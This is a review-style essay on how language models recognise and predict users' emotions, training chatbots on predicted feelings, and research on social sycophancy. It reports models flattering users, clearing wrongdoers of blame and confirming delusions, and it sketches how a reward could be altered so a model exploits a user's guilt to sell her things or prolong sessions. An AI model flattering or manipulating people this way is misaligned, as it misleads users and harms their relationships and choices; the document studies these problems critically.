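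Models do worse when they see only one sentence. *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sorting 1,000 sentences into 13 categories. GPT-5.4 got 39% right, Claude 38% and Gemini 40%, while random guessing would get about 8%. All three did well on sarcasm and desire but failed on love, confusion and shame. However, a single sentence often fits several emotions and the test accepted only one answer, so some of these failures may be disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

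Shame may be harder to read than anger because people hide it. Angry people often want others to know, so they describe what someone did and why it was unfair, which reveals both the appraisal and the feeling. People who are ashamed may leave out the worst part of the story or say they feel guilty instead. If they also hide their shame from the researchers, a model that correctly detects it will be marked wrong.

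None of these studies tested that explanation, and it can't fully account for the results. Disgust was even harder for the models to find, although people have less reason to hide it. Stronger evidence is that models also struggle with embarrassment that observers can see. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models with observers who had labelled other people's Reddit comments. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation with the observers' labels was 0.41 for remorse, 0.33 for anger, 0.26 for disgust and 0.18 for embarrassment. Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar figures.

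Inoshita and colleagues attribute such differences largely to vocabulary. Gratitude has tell-tale words such as "thank you", and remorse has words such as "sorry". The models' correlation for gratitude was about 0.7. Across 28 categories, the models agreed better with people on emotions that have such words (r = 0.51). Readers often have to infer embarrassment and shame from the situation, which may fit guilt equally well.

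Models can also identify roughly the right feeling but choose a word that is too strong or too weak. In the Reddit posts that Shu and colleagues studied, people wrote "embarrassed" nearly twice as often as "ashamed", but the best models overused "ashamed". An assistant that tells a mildly embarrassed user that she must feel ashamed makes her feeling sound much worse than it is. The models also understated feelings, writing "angry" for 29% of the people who had said they were furious.

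### The right emotion for the wrong reason

A model can name an emotion correctly without working out how the person appraised the event. In CAREBench, GPT-5.2 matched human observers at recognising anger but was less accurate at estimating whether the narrator held someone else responsible, an appraisal on which anger largely depends. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.45, against 0.40 for the observers and 0.39 for Claude. GPT-5.2 may have recognised anger from words like "frustrated" in the stories. A model anticipating anger couldn't rely on such words, because the person would not yet have reacted.

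Sun and colleagues had each model write out, in the narrator's voice, how the narrator saw the event, and then gave it this explanation along with the story. This lowered F1 for negative emotions by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.06 for Claude. The researchers noticed that the models tended to exaggerate. For example, one Michigan fan explained that they hadn't felt in control of a lost game because they were only watching from home, but Claude's version described the fan as feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". Shu and colleagues had similarly found that most of the older models they tested became worse at supplying the missing emotion word when told to think step by step.

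Sun and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they replaced the narrator's explanation of an event with that of an observer who had appraised it differently. The predictions of GPT-5.2 and Claude generally moved in the direction that the observer's ratings implied. So the stronger models do use information about a person's appraisals when it is given to them, but they are weak at inferring it themselves.

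Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4's anger ratings depended more than people's did on whether a person had caused the event (a coefficient of 0.23, against 0.15 for people) and less on how unpleasant the event was (−0.48 against −0.68). They considered such differences negligible compared with the similarities. Still, a system that gave too much weight to blame would predict anger over trivial slights.

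### Differences between people and cultures

Even a perfect estimate of the average reaction will be wrong about many individuals. In the dataset of Reddit comments that Inoshita and colleagues used, labellers all chose the same emotion for only 14% of comments. The researchers collected 40 answers from each model for each of 2,000 comments, and checked whether the answers varied more on comments the labellers disagreed about. They did, but only slightly, with a correlation of 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same dataset, reached 0.47.

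GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also identified more disapproval in the comments than people did, by 18 and 16 percentage points respectively. A customer-service chatbot with this bias might apologise to people who were only asking a question.

GPT-4 gave similarly tidy answers about the 200 short stories. Tak and Gratch trained a classifier to identify each story's intended emotion from ratings of ten appraisals. It was right 95% of the time with GPT-4's ratings and 46% with people's. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-4 is in effect one rater and the human ratings came from many. But the result also means that GPT-4's ratings fit appraisal theory more closely than people's do, which is a drawback if the aim is to predict people.

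Telling a model who the person is doesn't seem to help much. When Li and colleagues added the author's age, gender and race to the instructions, the models' scores barely changed. Sun and colleagues gave four open models a short profile of each observer, including personality traits, and asked them to reproduce the spread of the observers' ratings. The profiles brought Qwen's average ratings closer to the observers' but moved Llama's further away. By contrast, every model estimated a narrator's appraisals at least slightly better after reading the narrator's own explanation of the event. Most models also scored better at naming the narrators' emotions when their guesses were pooled across stories, although the average score per story hardly changed. An assistant would therefore probably learn more by asking a user how she sees the situation than by looking up her age.

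There is less evidence across cultures. The CAREBench participants all spoke English as their first language and lived in Britain or the United States, and the Reddit comments were also in English. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained on Western texts often depart from the moral judgments of people elsewhere. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) also reports a mismatch between models and human cultural norms about emotion.

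Tests in several languages can still omit important moral emotions. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tests whether models can pick the emotion that best fits a situation in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and English. Its 14 options include anger, disgust and embarrassment, but not guilt or shame. A model could get every question right and still misjudge how a family in Cairo or Chengdu would feel about a daughter who forgot to visit her mother in hospital.

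### Knowing when a guess is wrong

Inaccurate guesses do less harm if the system assigns them low confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right.

Dillion and colleagues tested this on moral judgments. They had 727 Americans rate the morality of the acts described in 144 short scenarios, from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Four models, the newest a version of GPT-5, rated the same scenarios, then reported their confidence and estimated how much people's answers would vary. The models were poor at predicting their own errors but fairly good at predicting how much people would disagree.

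This result complicates the finding that models' answers vary too little. Inoshita and colleagues measured variety by asking the same question many times, whereas Dillion and colleagues got a more realistic range by asking the models directly how much people's answers would vary. Repeated answers may therefore understate how well models can predict disagreement. However, the scenarios concerned whether an act was wrong, and predicting how someone will feel about it could be harder.

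If the result does hold for emotions, an assistant could use it to decide when to ask users how they feel. Suppose it predicts that people in the woman's position would react very differently from one another, some with guilt and others with irritation at a brother who promised to remind them. It then has a good reason to ask her how she feels before it drafts an apology that assumes she feels guilty. But it couldn't tell if her reaction was unusual. If nearly everyone else would feel guilty and she doesn't, the assistant would predict little disagreement and have no reason to ask.

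## Can a system foresee how a user will react to its next message?

On present evidence, a system can predict only roughly how a user will react to its next message. In a test on customer-service chats, trained models correctly predicted the emotion in a customer's next message a little over half the time, and always guessing "neutral" would have done nearly as well. Researchers are already using predicted feelings to train chatbots, but they have tested these chatbots almost entirely on simulated users.

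### A test with hidden operators

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) describes EmoWOZ-CS, a collection of 2,148 customer-service chats. The researchers told 179 Dutch speakers that they would be chatting with automated agents, but student workers wrote the agents' replies, a setup called a Wizard of Oz experiment. Each participant had 12 conversations, playing a customer in an invented situation. In one, an airline has lost the customer's suitcase, with all her souvenirs in it, on the way back from Miami.

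In instructions hidden from the participants, the researchers also told the operators to leave the customer in a positive, neutral or negative mood in each conversation. Chatbots sometimes annoy people by mistake, and the researchers wanted examples of replies that do this.

Trained annotators then labelled the emotions in every customer message. Their list included anger, annoyance, disappointment and gratitude, but not guilt or shame. Disgust appeared only in the definition of anger. The experiment therefore covers only one of the four painful moral emotions, anger.

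The annotators' labels served as the correct answers, so a model succeeds if it predicts the emotion a reader will see in the customer's next message, which may differ from what the customer feels. Participants labelled their own messages in their first conversation, and their labels agreed with the annotators' at only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.61. Of the messages that either a participant or an annotator labelled angry, both chose anger for only 23%.

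### How the prediction works

Labat and colleagues combined two predictions of the customer's next emotion. One model read only the operator's latest turn, and the other read only the customer's turn before that. Each gave every possible emotion a score, and the researchers combined the scores with this formula:

combined score = λ × (score from the operator's turn) + (1 − λ) × (score from the customer's turn)

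The system predicted the emotion with the highest combined score. The number λ sets the weight given to the operator's turn. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that worked best on conversations set aside for this purpose.

Suppose a customer calmly reports a lost suitcase and the operator replies with a joke. The model that reads the joke might score anger at 0.6 and neutral at 0.3, while the model that reads the calm report scores them at 0.1 and 0.8 (these numbers are invented). If λ, the weight on the first model, is 0.8, anger scores higher overall, 0.50 to 0.40, but if λ is 0.5, neutral does, 0.55 to 0.35.

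For comparison, the researchers trained another model to label the customer's message after reading it. They also used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to predict the next emotion from the same two turns without training it on these chats. The table shows the results for the English version of the conversations. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

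| Model | Accuracy, all emotions | F1 for anger | F1 for gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, reads the customer's message | 74% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Trained, must foresee the message | 55% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 nano, must foresee the message | 21% | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Across both languages and two versions of the method, the trained predictors were right 53 to 55% of the time. Half of all turns were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 50%. When the task was only to predict how pleasant or unpleasant the next message would be, on a five-point scale, accuracy was 65 to 66%. Always guessing the midpoint would have scored 65%, because that is the share of turns that fell there.

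The operator's latest turn provided nearly all the useful information. A model given only that turn was right 53% of the time, while one given only the customer's previous turn did slightly worse than always guessing "neutral". This is somewhat encouraging for a system meant to choose its words well, because it suggests that a customer's next reaction depends more on what she has just been told than on her earlier mood. But each model was given very little of the conversation, too little to show, for example, that the operator was asking for the booking number for the third time. Labat and colleagues suggest giving future models the whole conversation.

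GPT-5 nano had the opposite weakness to the trained predictors, predicting "neutral" far too rarely. This severely reduced its overall accuracy, but it was better than they were at foreseeing anger. Labat and colleagues suggest that it may detect irritation that customers feel but don't express. Or it may simply overestimate their anger, and we can't tell from the annotators' labels which explanation is right. Much stronger models are now available, so GPT-5 nano's scores are weak evidence of what the best systems could do.

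### Why most warnings of anger would be false

A company might use such a predictor to flag a chatbot's reply as likely to anger the customer before it is sent. Anger appeared in about 6% of the turns in EmoWOZ-CS, and reactions that rare are hard to predict reliably.

Suppose customers react angrily in 60 of 1,000 turns, and a warning system catches 60% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest (both percentages are invented). It would give 36 correct warnings and 94 false ones, so only 28% of its warnings would be right, and it would miss 24 angry reactions. Even so, its F1 for anger would be 0.38, about twice that of the trained predictor in the English test.

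Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct warnings more than catching more of the angry customers would. If the system caught 90% of those customers but still gave false alarms on 10% of the other turns, 54 of its 148 warnings would be correct, or 36%. If it still caught 60% but gave false alarms on 2% of the other turns, about 36 of 55 would be correct, or 65%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds to it. If the chatbot adds a clearer explanation of the refund rules, a calm customer only spends a few extra seconds reading, but she may be irritated if it tells her that it understands how furious she must be.

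### Which replies came before anger or gratitude

Labat and colleagues also counted which emotions followed each kind of reply. After an inappropriate reply, such as a remark about the "stupid questions" the operator gets, anger made up 24% of the labels on the customer's next turn. After an explanation, gratitude made up 35%.

Apologies and expressions of empathy had less impressive results. Gratitude made up 24% of the labels after an apology and 11% after an expression of empathy, while anger made up 7% and 5%. Labat and colleagues suggest that empathy may mean little to customers who think it comes from a machine. Another possible explanation is that operators apologise when something has gone wrong, while customers say thank you when someone has solved their problem. Anger could therefore follow apologies more often than explanations, even if every apology made the customer calmer.

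The operators' secret instructions give better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned them, instead of letting operators choose how to treat each customer. In conversations long enough to analyse, 52% of those with a positive target ended positively, 49% of those with a neutral target ended neutrally and 51% of those with a negative target ended negatively. Conversations with positive and neutral targets ended in much the same way, so trying to please customers achieved little more than dealing with them neutrally. Operators also said they found it difficult to steer towards one of these targets instead of the other. Conversations with negative targets made up a third of the total but contained 74% of the angry messages, so operators could evidently make customers angry.

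EmoWOZ-CS can't show whether a system would choose well between several drafts, because each customer saw only one reply at each point and nobody knows how they would have reacted to another. A predictor could do well on this test just by learning that most customers stay calm, and still be no use for choosing between an apology and an explanation. A less accurate predictor might be useful if it could identify which of two drafts was more likely to annoy the customer.

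### Training a model on predicted feelings

A system can learn from predictions of users' reactions during training, so it doesn't have to predict a reaction each time it replies. In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses, receives a score called a reward for each, and gradually changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the reward is based on a prediction of how the user will feel, the model learns to write replies that should produce the feelings that earn high scores.

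In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this method at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to talk with users played by another model, DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user had a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. Qwen2.5-7B's reward was the final score divided by 100.

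The trained model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. In casual conversation it improved less, from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned how DeepSeek-V3 portrays a comforted person.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, made the predictions more explicit. They based their method on appraisal theory and first taught a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write out the facts of the situation, what the user needs, how she appraises the situation, what she feels and how best to reply. Reinforcement learning then followed these steps:

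1. The model drafts four possible replies to the user's message.
2. For each draft, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the reply would change her needs, appraisals and emotions.
3. Another model, GPT-5 mini, plays the user and answers.
4. GPT-5 mini also acts as the judge, scoring the draft and the predicted reaction.
5. The training program compares the drafts' rewards and adjusts the model to make replies like the better ones more likely.

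The last step scores each draft relative to the others. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the four drafts earn 2, 3, 3 and 4 points, the best gets about +1.4, the worst about −1.4 and the other two 0.

In one of the paper's examples, a user with a deadline tomorrow says she feels like shutting down because her manager has just asked for another revision. The draft reply tells her that she should make a checklist and finish one section at a time. The model predicts that being told what she should do may make her feel even more pressured, so a better reply would acknowledge that she is overwhelmed and suggest one small step. This prediction identifies what in the reply could make her feel worse, which a label such as "anxious" would not.

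Zhang and colleagues also let the model predict several steps ahead, since a comforting reply can cause trouble later. They prove that ignoring everything after *n* steps changes a reply's estimated value by at most γⁿ ÷ (1 − γ) times the largest reward possible in one step. Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.5, the largest possible error falls from that reward with one step to a quarter of it with three. This limit doesn't cover errors in the predictions themselves, which build up with each step. In practice, predicting more than three steps ahead helped little.

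On a set of everyday emotional situations, the trained model reached a resolution the judge considered satisfactory in 92.1% of conversations, compared with 88.7% before training. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained with RLVER's method reached 91.1%. When they removed the reward for predicted reactions from their own method, the figure fell to 87.2%, so the predictions seem to have helped.

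### What simulated users can't show

All of these gains come from conversations with simulated users. GPT-5 mini wrote the examples for EmoLLM's first stage of training, then played the user and judged the replies during reinforcement learning. If GPT-5 mini overrates phrases like "that sounds really overwhelming", a model that learns to use them will score well even if real users find them tiresome. The real customers in EmoWOZ-CS showed much less gratitude after expressions of empathy than after explanations. But they wanted practical things such as refunds and suitcases, and people looking for comfort may react differently.

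Both teams offer some evidence that their scores are relevant to real people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simulated user's emotion score correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. Zhang and colleagues had raters compare 100 sets of conversations without knowing which model had produced each, and the raters tended to prefer EmoLLM. But the users in those conversations were simulated, and nobody asked real users how EmoLLM's replies made them feel.

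A single score such as RLVER's also can't distinguish guilt from anger. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses simulated users with a more detailed written state, which records how strong an emotion is, what it is about and what caused it. For example, the state could say that a user feels moderate guilt about her mother because she forgot to visit. It also includes how much the user trusts the assistant and what raised or lowered that trust. This would help developers avoid losing users' trust by misleading them, but it would also help developers find out how far the assistant can push users.

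### Changing what the prediction is for

EmoLLM's total reward is a weighted sum of several scores, and the developers choose the weights. A company could use the same method to sell things by changing only one part.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | In a version built to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the reply fits the facts | Keep |
| Appraisal | Whether the reasoning about the user makes sense | Keep |
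| Predicted reaction | Whether the user would plausibly react this way, and whether that fits the chosen strategy | Keep |
| Overthinking (subtracted) | How much needless reasoning the model did | Keep |
| Emotional improvement | How much better the user seems to feel by the end | Replace with whether she buys |

The judge scores the first four parts at every turn and the last one over the whole conversation. The reward for the predicted reaction depends on whether the prediction is plausible and fits the strategy. A reply that is likely to make the user more anxious doesn't fit a strategy of calming her, but it might fit very well if the strategy is to sell her something.

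In the earlier example, the shop's assistant tells a woman her mother must have been watching the door all afternoon, and offers her a bouquet. EmoLLM's original reward would penalise this reply if it left her feeling worse. If purchases were in the last row instead, the reply would earn a high reward whenever guilt led her to buy. The reliability score would give her limited protection. It could penalise a claim the assistant had made up, but if the woman had mentioned that her mother waited all afternoon, the assistant would only be repeating a fact.

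A company that wanted to keep users talking longer would put session length in the last row. The original reward seems to have made conversations shorter. In the everyday emotional situations, successful conversations took an average of 1.9 replies to reach a resolution after training, down from 3.0. A company that earns money from the time people spend in its app might consider that a failure.

RLVER would need an even simpler change, since its reward is essentially the final emotion score. Its instructions to the model already define the goal as improving the friend's mood or making the relationship closer, but the reward measures only mood.

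Neither team trained a model to sell or to prolong conversations, so it is uncertain how well this would work. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, offers some indirect evidence. In simulated negotiations, models that predicted the other side's emotions more accurately got better results. The predictions may not have caused the success, since more capable models may be better at both. A company that could train on real users' purchases or approval wouldn't need explicit predictions, because the model could learn which messages work without naming the emotions behind them.

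### Does the model keep the user's feelings separate from its own?

EmoLLM writes out its predictions of the user's reaction only during training. Afterwards it replies without them, so someone who wanted to know what reaction a reply was meant to produce would have no prediction to read. They might have to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

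*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study of this kind by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To find a pattern associated with each emotion, they took the model's average activations for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the others. The patterns also affected the model's behavior. For example, strengthening the one for "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of the truth.

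The researchers found one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other person in the conversation. The model used the same two sets for users, the assistant and fictional characters. It therefore distinguishes the user's emotions from the assistant's, but neither set is reserved for one or the other. While the assistant is speaking, the second set represents the user's emotions, and when the user replies, the first set does. Here, the assistant's emotions are those the model represents the assistant character as having. Williams argues that the evidence doesn't yet show that models have states that work like pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

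Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar arrangement in another model, Qwen3-32B, though they studied character traits instead of emotions. They gave it 10,000 texts, each describing eight people with traits such as patience or ambition, and trained simple classifiers to read the traits from its activations. At each point, the activations contained the trait of the person being described and, in a largely separate form, that of the previous person. When the user and the assistant took turns describing people, the model had no fixed place for what either had said, even when they described themselves.

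Bogdan and Lindsey also found that a model can contain information without using it for a given task. The classifiers could read the previous person's trait from the activations, but to answer direct questions, such as whether anyone in the story was tall, the model used the activations from the original description rather than this later copy. So finding a sign of the user's guilt in the activations while the assistant was writing wouldn't prove that the assistant had chosen its words to exploit her guilt.

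A stronger test is to change the model's activations and check whether its output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this test to appraisals. When the researchers strengthened the model's representation of a person's own responsibility for an event, the emotion it inferred changed from sadness to guilt, as appraisal theory predicts. This suggests that models use something like an appraisal to infer emotions, rather than only matching situations to emotion words.

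Keeman (2026) points out in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies of emotions inside models used texts with explicit emotion words. The researchers may therefore have mistaken a model's response to a word like "devastated" for an understanding of the situation. This matters especially for anticipation, which can't rely on such words. The woman who forgot her mother asked only for help with a message. A model would have to infer from the situation alone that a sentence about her mother waiting all afternoon will make her feel guilty. These studies don't show whether the model's activations contain that prediction before it writes the sentence.

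## When does sparing a user's feelings help, and when does it mislead?

Sparing people embarrassment can help them talk about problems they would otherwise hide. It can also mislead them, for example when an assistant tells a user who has hurt someone that she did nothing wrong. In experiments, people who received such advice were less willing to apologise. The assistant's judgement of their behaviour mattered much more than its tone, so an assistant can be gentle without saying anything false. However, models trained to sound warm tend to make more mistakes.

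### Admitting embarrassing things to a machine

People who worry about what others think of them may find a machine easier to confide in. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It's only a computer*, where an animated character on a screen interviewed people about their health. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control said they were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

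Stigma seems to make chatbots more attractive. *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity* (Miles, West and Nadarzynski, 2021) surveyed 237 people in Britain about how acceptable they would find a doctor, a chatbot or both for various health problems. People preferred doctors overall and found chatbots least acceptable for severe problems, but they found chatbots more acceptable when the problem carried a stigma. Some problems are both severe and stigmatised. Blood in the stool, for example, is embarrassing to mention and can be a sign of cancer, so a chatbot that makes it easier to mention also needs to send the person to a doctor.

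Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024), in *Avoiding embarrassment online*, found that people buying embarrassing products responded better to an assistant that was clearly a chatbot than to a human one. Making the chatbot seem human weakened this advantage. A chatbot that tells a customer it understands how embarrassed she must be could therefore spoil her sense that nobody has noticed, which is what she liked about it.

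Confiding in a machine may also do people as much good as confiding in a person. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Ho, Hancock and Miner had participants talk about their feelings to what they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Both groups benefited equally, but every partner was actually a person. The experiment therefore tested the effect of believing that one is talking to a chatbot, not the effect of replies a chatbot would have written.

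### Empathetic replies and useful replies

People usually rate language models' replies to patients as more empathetic than doctors' replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to early 2025. Six of them compared the two directly, and five of those found the models' replies more empathetic. In one large study, evaluators judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies to be empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'.

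Across the four studies whose results could be combined, the models' replies scored an average of 1.02 standard deviations higher than the physicians' replies. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width, the average model reply would score higher than about 85% of the physicians' replies. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.44 to 1.60, which would put that share anywhere from 67% to 95%. Part of the gap may reflect time pressure, since doctors often answer messages in a hurry and the models wrote longer replies.

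High ratings for empathy don't show that patients end up better off. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial or measured long-term trust, and the results for patient satisfaction were mixed. One of the clearest benefits came from better explanations. When GPT-4 simplified pathology reports, patients' comprehension scores were 7.98 out of 10, compared with 5.23 for the originals, and consultations took 70% less time.

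*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange in which a 32-year-old woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making new friends. A DeepSeek model began by saying that it wanted to validate her feelings, which it called completely normal. A human suggested that she join a mother-and-baby group, where she would at least have motherhood in common with the others. DeepSeek's opening would probably score higher for empathy, but the human's suggestion gave her a practical way to meet people.

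### Siding with whoever is asking

Cheng, Yu and their co-authors study what they call social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's "face" too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect it by praising the user or by keeping quiet about her mistakes.

The researchers compared 11 models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, while people did so in 22%. The models also avoided giving clear guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people. These figures alone don't show that the models did anything wrong, since many people who ask for advice also want comfort.

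A second, more revealing test uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They asked every model for a verdict on both versions. A model failed only if it cleared both people of blame, so it could disagree with the readers and still pass.

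On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small open model Llama-3-8B.

Some of these verdicts for both sides may be less sycophantic than they look. In one pair of stories, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, while in the other version the mother describes a "much-needed night" out with her coworkers. Each story leaves out something the other includes, and a friend who heard only one might also side with the teller. But an assistant always hears only one side, so it should be slow to declare anyone blameless.

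Training probably contributes to the problem. Developers often train models on pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. In three such datasets, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but training can amplify whatever the preferred replies have in common. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. It describes reports of users frightened by their experiences, whose assistants kept confirming their delusions instead of suggesting ordinary explanations.

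Newer models still have this habit, and it may be worse in the versions most people use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally test. The apps were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.6 times as high on some measures. DeepSeek was an exception on the two-sided test, where it cleared both people in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82% through its programming interface.

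### What flattering advice does to apologies

The best evidence on how such advice affects people comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on cases where Reddit readers had agreed that the user was in the wrong, and the models took the user's side in 51% of them.

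In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot set up to either approve or disapprove of their actions. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the differences in ratings between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

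| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, advice labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. People know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does, and may already have made up their minds. The effect for real conflicts was still half a point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for one conversation.

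These are statements about what people would do, and some of those people might have apologised anyway. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell whether approval made people less willing to apologise, disapproval made them more willing, or both. Cheng and her co-authors had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. So when an assistant tries to stay out of a quarrel, a user may take its silence about her mistake to mean that she didn't make one.

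Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the adviser for similar questions. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the first experiment, half the replies sounded warm and human, and the other half sounded neutral and machine-like. Disapproval worked about as well in either tone, which suggests that bad news can be delivered kindly without losing its effect, at least when a researcher has fixed in advance what the reply will say.

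### Warmer models make more mistakes

Developers who train a model to be warm usually can't control what every reply says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this training also changes the content of replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

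The warm models made more errors than the original models on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

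As a check, the researchers repeated the training on three of the models with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so the extra mistakes probably came from the warmth and not from the retraining itself. Simply instructing models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The study didn't test guilt or shame. It tested sadness, which isn't a moral emotion, and anger, which didn't significantly change the gap. Warmth training may therefore do more damage when users seem sad than when they seem angry, and a user who feels guilty or ashamed could easily seem sad. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how wording affects sycophancy, argues that tests with neutral prompts may underestimate the risk, because real users often express distress or a wish for validation.

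These results are consistent with the finding that a friendly tone is harmless. Cheng et al. changed the tone but kept the verdict the same, whereas Ibrahim et al. trained models to sound warm and let their answers vary. The models may have learned from human conversations that kind people avoid contradicting someone who is upset. The five models are fairly old, and developers may now have better ways to train for warmth.

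### Being honest without being cold

Many tests of sycophancy can't distinguish kindness from flattery. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that sycophantic replies often look like polite or empathetic ones, and that the same words can be harmless in one conversation and misleading in another. If a test counts every expression of sympathy as a fault, developers who train a model to score well on it may produce one that ignores people's feelings.

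*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings and whether it agrees with an unsupported belief. Suppose a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects that he did it on purpose. A good reply acknowledges her frustration and also says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A sycophantic reply agrees that he did it on purpose. A cold reply corrects her without acknowledging that she is upset.

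In one study, eight recent models had ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for the answer she wanted. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. Seven of the eight rarely mishandled the user's feelings. Most of the sycophancy appeared only after the first reply, once the user had started to push back.

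The table shows how two of the models performed when the researchers told them to put accuracy first, and when they asked for both accuracy and warmth. A model mishandles feelings if it ignores them, misdescribes them or overrides the user's choices.

| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Mishandled feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
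| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

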